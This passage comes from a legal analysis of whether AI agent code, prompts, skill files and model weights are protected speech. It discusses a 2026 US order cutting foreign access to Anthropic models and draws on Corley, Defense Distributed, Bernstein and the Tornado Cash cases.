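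Alternatives were available almost immediately. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone could download and run on their own machines. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present these as responses to Washington. The order is unlikely to have led anyone to train a model that quickly, so it probably affected the advertising and perhaps the release dates. The models would have come out anyway, but the order gave foreign customers a new reason to want them.

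Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order did lasting damage to trust in American AI. Some European lawmakers did call Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. But Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote on the day Fable returned, too early to know whether customers would leave. They report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models. Most of that growth came before the order, so it can't measure the damage.

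The substitutes may not have been as good as Mythos, which Anthropic called better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Blocking foreign access for 18 days might have helped a government worried about that ability, if Commerce had used the time to fix a serious problem. Whether the problem was serious is still disputed, and Commerce has not published its evidence.

People who ran agents on Fable kept their scaffolds and could connect them to Opus 4.8, to a rival's model or to GLM-5.2. If an order had targeted the scaffold instead, Anthropic could have stopped offering Claude Code to foreigners that same evening, but anyone with API access to Fable could have kept using the model with a hundred-line replacement scaffold.

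## Whether agent code counts as speech

If the US government required a licence to publish agent software, a developer would probably sue under the First Amendment, as Karn, Bernstein and Junger did over encryption. The developer could probably persuade a judge that the amendment covers readable code and English prompts posted for other people to study. Winning the case would be harder, because the government can still restrict covered code for what it does if it has an important reason. The outcome would depend largely on which part of the agent the government restricted, and on whether it restricted publication or only how companies run agents. The most useful cases since the encryption lawsuits concern DVDs, printable guns and a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency.

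### Corley and the DVD program

Eric Corley posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Anthropic later used against copies of Claude Code, also bans distributing such tools, and film studios sued Corley under that ban. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that the First Amendment covered the code but upheld the ban.

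The judges considered whom a programmer is addressing. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the appeals ruling on printable guns, summarises how they treated three audiences:

- Computers: commands to a machine are never speech.
- Ordinary users: what a program tells them may be speech if they think about it before acting.
- Other programmers: the First Amendment covers code that they can understand, even object code.

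The judges in *Corley* took their approach to computers and ordinary users from *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a case about a program that told customers when to trade currency futures. Its sellers wanted customers to follow the signals without thinking. An agent that places the trades itself leaves the customer even less to think about. The *Corley* judges added that a brief human action doesn't make a program's function expressive, so asking the customer to click "approve" before each trade probably wouldn't make the agent's function expressive either.

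Corley lost because the ban applied to what the program could make a computer do, regardless of the ideas it might convey to programmers. The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found the ban justified. Rozenshtein (2024) notes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the order they upheld stopped Corley from distributing the source code. A developer of agent software could likewise convince a court that the code is speech and still have to take it down.

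### The printable gun case

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless it stopped offering them to people in the state. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone there, other than a licensed gun manufacturer, digital models that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued, arguing that all computer code is speech.

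On 12 February 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. Judge Krause agreed with earlier appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but refused to assume that it does, because all code has a function. A developer must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The amendment does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

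Krause rejected the comparison between code and a musical score that Judge Martin had made in *Junger*. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, but a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's point that although robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to do it, nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one. This example works better for running code than for posting it, because someone who publishes a program has described a task in detail but hasn't yet carried it out.

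The company also argued that its files were information and that the Supreme Court treats information as speech. Krause found that the Court's decisions did not go that far. She thought code was more like aeronautical charts, which an earlier court had compared to a compass because pilots use them as tools.

Krause held that judges should decide whether the amendment covers code by looking at the facts of each case:

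1. What is the code's technical form, such as source code or object code?
2. How do people use it in context?
3. Who is communicating through it, and with whom?
4. Is its purpose to perform a function, express an idea or both?
5. What, if anything, does it communicate?

She did not explain how much weight each answer carries, because the company's complaint left almost all of the questions unanswered. The company listed many file types without explaining which ones could program a printer. Some of the files were plain text about gun laws, which New Jersey had not restricted. The company asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value, but it gave no supporting facts and declined the trial judge's offer to let it add them.

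The result was therefore narrower than *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* suggested. That piece came from Everytown Law, a gun-control group that had supported New Jersey in court. Krause did not decide whether the state could justify its law against a developer who showed that the files communicated ideas. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) more fairly reported that technology companies now had a better chance of First Amendment protection, but that the outcome would depend on how expressive judges found their code.

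#### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April 2026, and the company asked the Supreme Court to hear it on 10 August. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue for the company that Krause considered the code's function too early. Judges accept that threats and incitement are speech, and only then ask when the government may punish them. Similarly, they say, a judge should consider a program's practical effects only after deciding that the First Amendment applies, when weighing the government's reasons for restricting the program.

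The order matters because the government has to produce evidence only if the First Amendment covers the code. Under Krause's test, a developer may have to explain an unfamiliar technology in the complaint to show that it does, while Martin's approach covers programs in source code almost automatically.

This disagreement is real, but the case is not ideal for resolving it, despite what Blackman and Flores say, because the company never made clear which of its files New Jersey had restricted. The company might have lost before Martin too. Blackman and Flores also cite a 2022 decision in which the D.C. Circuit called writing code protected speech, but nobody in that case disputed the point.

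New Jersey first chose not to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of 2 December, the docket listed no decision on the petition (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026, No. 26-184). The request is weak evidence of what will happen, since a single justice can prompt one, as Edwards (2026) notes in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

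The petition also raises the question of whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas, where it began. If the justices took only that question and sent the case back, Krause's opinion might lose its force without any ruling on code, much as Fletcher's opinion for Bernstein did. For now, federal trial judges in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware have to follow it, but judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, do not. Krause's test may spread anyway, since a federal judge in Florida adopted it within two weeks in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, another case in which the plaintiff had not given enough facts.

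### Which parts of a scaffold are covered

A judge who used Krause's test would probably reach different answers for different parts of a scaffold.

| Part | Technical form and usual use | Who communicates with whom | What it conveys | Does the First Amendment cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published source code | Text that people study, change and run | Developers with other developers, and with computers | How the loop, tools and safeguards work | Probably |
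| Compiled package | Machine form that people install | Developer with a computer | Little that a person can read | Doubtful |
| Configuration | Settings that a program loads | Mostly a user with a program | Limits, addresses, lists of allowed commands | Usually not, unless it also explains something |
| Prompts and skill files | Ordinary language that people and models read | Authors with people, models or both | How to do a job | Probably, if published for people to read |
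| Hosted service | A program on the company's server | The customer receives no code | Nothing through the code itself | Not the operation; perhaps some of the output |

#### Source code, packages and settings

Someone who publishes the source code of an agent framework has a strong case that it is speech. Developers read one another's code and suggest changes, and researchers use small scaffolds such as mini-swe-agent to compare models. Fletcher relied on similar evidence about cryptographers, and Defense Distributed offered nothing like it. But Krause looked at the particular use of code that a law restricts. The First Amendment might therefore cover a scaffold that a researcher posts alongside an experiment, but not the same file when a company sells it to customers who never open it.

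Compiled packages are harder to classify as speech. In *Corley*, the judges thought object code could inform another programmer, but Krause described it as meant for computers to read. Rozenshtein adds that programmers rarely study it to learn how a program works. A company that compresses its code to stop outsiders reading it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, could hardly claim to be communicating with them.

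An agent's configuration file may contain only the address of a model, a limit of 50 steps and a list of commands the agent can run. Those settings mostly control what the program does. A security researcher who published a recommended configuration, with comments on why certain commands are dangerous, would have a better claim to protection as speech, because a ban on the file would also suppress the advice.

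#### Prompts and Bernstein's English instructions

A skill file can look like Bernstein's two sets of English instructions, which were closer to ordinary speech than his program was. A company could give the same page on preparing its monthly accounts to a new employee or to an agent. The employee has to understand the page and decide to follow it, but an agent may act on it before any person has read it. A government lawyer would argue that the file is then a command to a machine, which the Second Circuit does not treat as speech.

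The developer has the better argument if the file is public and people read it to learn how others get good results. The judges in *Corley* were thinking of programming commands that trigger a computer's circuits, not English sentences that a model has to interpret. Officials would also struggle to restrict a skill file for its function without looking at its content, because they would have to read its advice to find out whether it helps an agent attack a network. A rule that restricts text because of its message normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to tailor the rule narrowly.

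The government can answer with precedent. Paradis (2024) notes in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that courts have given the government considerable room to punish people for distributing instructions on making illegal drugs or evading tax. They usually applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that such laws target the activity and affect speech only incidentally.

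Krause's comparison with aeronautical charts could also help either side. The court that likened the charts to a compass contrasted them with a mushroom guidebook, which it treated as pure expression. A skill file that explains how to recognise a fraudulent invoice is more like the guidebook, while one that lists exact commands for an agent to run is more like the charts.

Prompts that nobody publishes have a much weaker claim to being speech. A scaffold may combine a few settings and tool descriptions into a prompt, send it to the model and delete it seconds later. If no person wrote the final text or ever reads it, it is hard to identify a speaker or an audience.

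#### Hosted agents

A customer who uses an agent on a company's server never sees its code, so the company would have to base a First Amendment claim on something else, most obviously the text the agent writes. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, because the model is a tool for their own expression. They do not think the amendment gives the model itself speech rights. This reasoning would help a customer whose agent drafts a political leaflet, but not one whose agent deletes files or moves money.

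### How the kind of rule changes the case

Even if the First Amendment covers a scaffold, the government can regulate it in several ways, and judges would not treat them all alike.

| Rule | Example | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to publish | A developer has to wait for approval before posting a new version | Prior restraint: clear standards, short deadlines and prompt court review |
| Ban on distribution | Nobody may share scaffolds designed to break into networks | Intermediate scrutiny if the ban targets function; strict scrutiny if it targets ideas |
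| Duty to notify | The author emails officials a web address when posting code | Probably intermediate scrutiny, or a test for forced disclosure |
| Liability for harm | A company pays damages when its agent wipes a customer's files | Ordinary injury law, with First Amendment limits on claims about published material |
| Limit on operating a service | A person has to approve every payment an agent makes | Usually only a reasonable basis; more if the limit restricts users' speech |

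#### A licence to publish

The government's best argument for a licence is that punishment after release would come too late. Anthropic could not recover every copy of Claude Code, and officials would have the same problem with a dangerous scaffold. The developer would answer that officials who can refuse or delay a licence can use that power against critics and researchers. Developers also update agent software constantly, so even a short wait for each version could leave users without an urgent security fix.

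Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for releasing AI models to survive if it has fair procedures. They expect far more trouble for a system that classifies AI research as secret, because judges would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Requiring a licence for a finished agent product would be closer to the licensing system, and banning a paper about how to build one would be closer to classification. For open-source projects the difference may disappear, because the published code is often the fullest account of the research.

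Their prediction is plausible, since Congress could add the safeguards that Bernstein's judges found missing. Both authors favour restricting dangerous AI, so their doubts about classification are stronger evidence than their confidence in licensing.

#### A ban on distribution

A ban does not let officials choose who may publish, so the law on prior restraints is less of an obstacle to it. *Corley* is the government's best precedent. A ban limited to scaffolds designed for breaking into networks would target what the scaffolds do. Krause wrote that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate coders' freedom of expression.

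The developer's best argument is that the ban wouldn't work. Under Martin's version of intermediate scrutiny in *Junger*, the government would have to show that the ban works, which would be difficult when a capable model can run well in a hundred-line scaffold or write its own. A ban on general-purpose frameworks would stop much lawful work to remove something an attacker could quickly replace. The government would have a stronger case for banning a specialised scaffold if it could show that outsiders found it hard to rebuild.

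A law's wording would also matter. Defense Distributed argued that the phrase "may be used" in New Jersey's law was too vague, because one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. Krause disagreed because the law covered only digital models that can program a 3D printer to make guns or gun parts. A ban on "code that may be used to run an AI agent" would have no such limit and might cover an ordinary web browser.

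#### A duty to notify

The best argument for copying the encryption rule of 2000 is that an author who only has to notify officials can publish at once, and the government still learns what is available. Bernstein challenged that rule too, but Judge Patel dismissed his case without deciding whether the rule was constitutional.

An opponent could argue that the duty forces people to speak to the government and may make them give up their anonymity, which the Supreme Court has protected for people who hand out political leaflets. The duty could also be a real burden on a project that changes its code many times a day. A duty to send a single email with a permanent web address would probably survive this challenge. If officials could delay the release after receiving the email, judges would treat the duty as a licensing requirement.

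#### Liability for harm

Liability rules let people publish code first and pay damages only if it causes harm. An injured customer would argue that the damage came from the agent's behavior, not from any idea in its code. Krause supports this argument, writing that the First Amendment does not give absolute protection to manufacturers whose products run on defective code.

Volunteers who publish a free framework have a good argument against being held liable for its misuse. The user chooses the model, connects the tools and sets the permissions, so the volunteers have little control over the result. If they had to pay for every misuse, many would stop publishing. One court refused to hold a publisher liable when readers relied on its mushroom guidebook and fell ill. A company that sells a working agent is more like an ordinary manufacturer.

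#### A limit on operating a service

The government could most easily defend a rule on how companies run agents. It could argue that an agent that makes payments is doing business, and that requiring human approval doesn't stop anyone from publishing or discussing the software.

The company's best argument would be about its customers' speech. Rozenshtein, who generally doubts that weights are speech, accepts that the government might violate users' rights by preventing them from using a model, just as it would by banning a video game. Blackman and Flores cite Justice Barrett's opinion in the social media case *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where she wrote that an algorithm may carry out people's own expressive choices. This argument is weak against a rule on payments and much stronger against an order that cuts people off from a writing or research tool. The June 2026 order against Fable and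 Mythos cut people off in this way, but no judge ruled on it.

The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A challenge to an export rule would therefore probably have to come from an American developer, or from an American who wanted to exchange code or ideas with people abroad.

### The dispute over model weights

Legal scholars have argued more about model weights than about scaffolds, but their reasoning applies to both. In 2024 a group of civil-society organisations and academics, relying on the source-code cases, told the government that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. EFF, which represented Bernstein, says his lawsuit established code as speech.

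Rozenshtein calls that a mistake. In his view, *Bernstein* shows only that something can be speech even though it is code. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of weights, which exist mainly to make a computer run a model. He would protect code when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He allows for rare exceptions, such as someone who distributes weights to protest AI regulation, but thinks the government could usually win those cases too.

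Paradis argues almost the reverse. He says weights are data, not instructions, and that a language model's weights represent a large collection of speech that its developers chose and arranged. The Supreme Court protects editors who compile other people's speech, so he thinks rules on the size, design or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. He points out that a digital photograph is still expression, even though nobody can read it in its raw form, just as nobody can read weights. He would give less protection to algorithms, because most of them express only "how to do something".

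Rozenshtein's reasoning gives a readable scaffold more protection than the model it calls, while Paradis's does the reverse. Under Paradis's approach, the government could restrict the distribution of an agent's loop if the restriction passed intermediate scrutiny, but would need a far stronger reason to restrict the model's weights. Paradis doesn't discuss prompts, which are harder to classify because they are instructions written in ordinary language.

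The comparison with a photograph is the weakest part of Paradis's case. A decoded photograph shows the picture its maker took, while a model produces whatever its user asks for, including contradictory answers. He acknowledges this but doubts that it matters under existing law. His argument about developers' choices in training is stronger. A model trained on one political channel's transcripts will give different answers from a model trained on another's, and a government that objected to those answers would clearly be regulating ideas.

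Mark and Scher agree with Rozenshtein that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They place the software around a model, including scaffolding, in a grey area. Part of their argument rests on a misreading. They say the Ninth Circuit decided that object code is not protected expression, but Fletcher expressly gave no opinion on that question. The scholars differ less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. All of them leave room for regulation, and none argues that the First Amendment protects everything a program does.

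Krause's ruling came after all of these articles. She used Kerr's criticism of *Junger*, which Rozenshtein had also relied on, and her test fits Rozenshtein's view of weights well. The test leaves room for Paradis's view, because a developer could still offer evidence that a particular set of weights communicates ideas. But it makes EFF's broad description of *Bernstein* harder to defend, at least in the Third Circuit.

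### Tornado Cash: publishing code and running a business

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which makes it hard to tell where money came from. Its core is a set of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a record shared by many computers). In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from using it. According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), officials alleged that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $600 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

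Users of the mixer challenged the sanctions and won. On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that Treasury could not sanction the contracts that nobody could change (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The law let Treasury block "property" in which foreigners had an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, but nobody, including the creators, could alter these contracts, remove them or keep others from using them, as 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) explains. Treasury lifted all the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025.

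The ruling interpreted a statute, so it does not show that autonomous code is speech, and Congress could still give Treasury wider powers. The ruling also applies poorly to agents. A smart contract keeps running on the blockchain without its authors, but an agent needs a model and a computer, and somebody controls both. Even if officials couldn't reach the author of a scaffold, they could regulate the company that provides the model or the person who runs the agent.

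In 2023 the Justice Department brought criminal charges against two developers of Tornado Cash, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) recounts the case from the perspective of Storm's supporters.

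Roman Storm was convicted of running a business rather than publishing a program. According to Mayer Brown, he and his co-founders could profit from Tornado Cash tokens they owned. The line between the two activities is still disputed. Storm has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* reported after the hearing that she seemed in no hurry to decide.

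In a brief supporting Storm, the DeFi Education Fund warned that his conviction would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code others misuse, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. That goes too far, because prosecutors still have to prove that a developer took part in a business that needed a licence. But the fear is reasonable, because many open-source developers would be at risk if earning money from a published program and maintaining it were enough to make someone its operator. Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from this kind of prosecution.

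Prosecutors want to retry Storm on the two unresolved charges. In August 2026 Failla postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027 but had not yet ruled on the request for acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

The same line would separate people who work on agents. A programmer who posts a framework and has no role in how others use it is mainly a publisher. A company that hosts the agent, charges for each task and can stop it at any time is running a service, and the First Amendment would give it little protection from ordinary business rules. Many projects give the code away and also sell a hosted version. Their developers could claim to be speakers when they publish the code, but would have to follow the same rules as any other company when they run it for customers.
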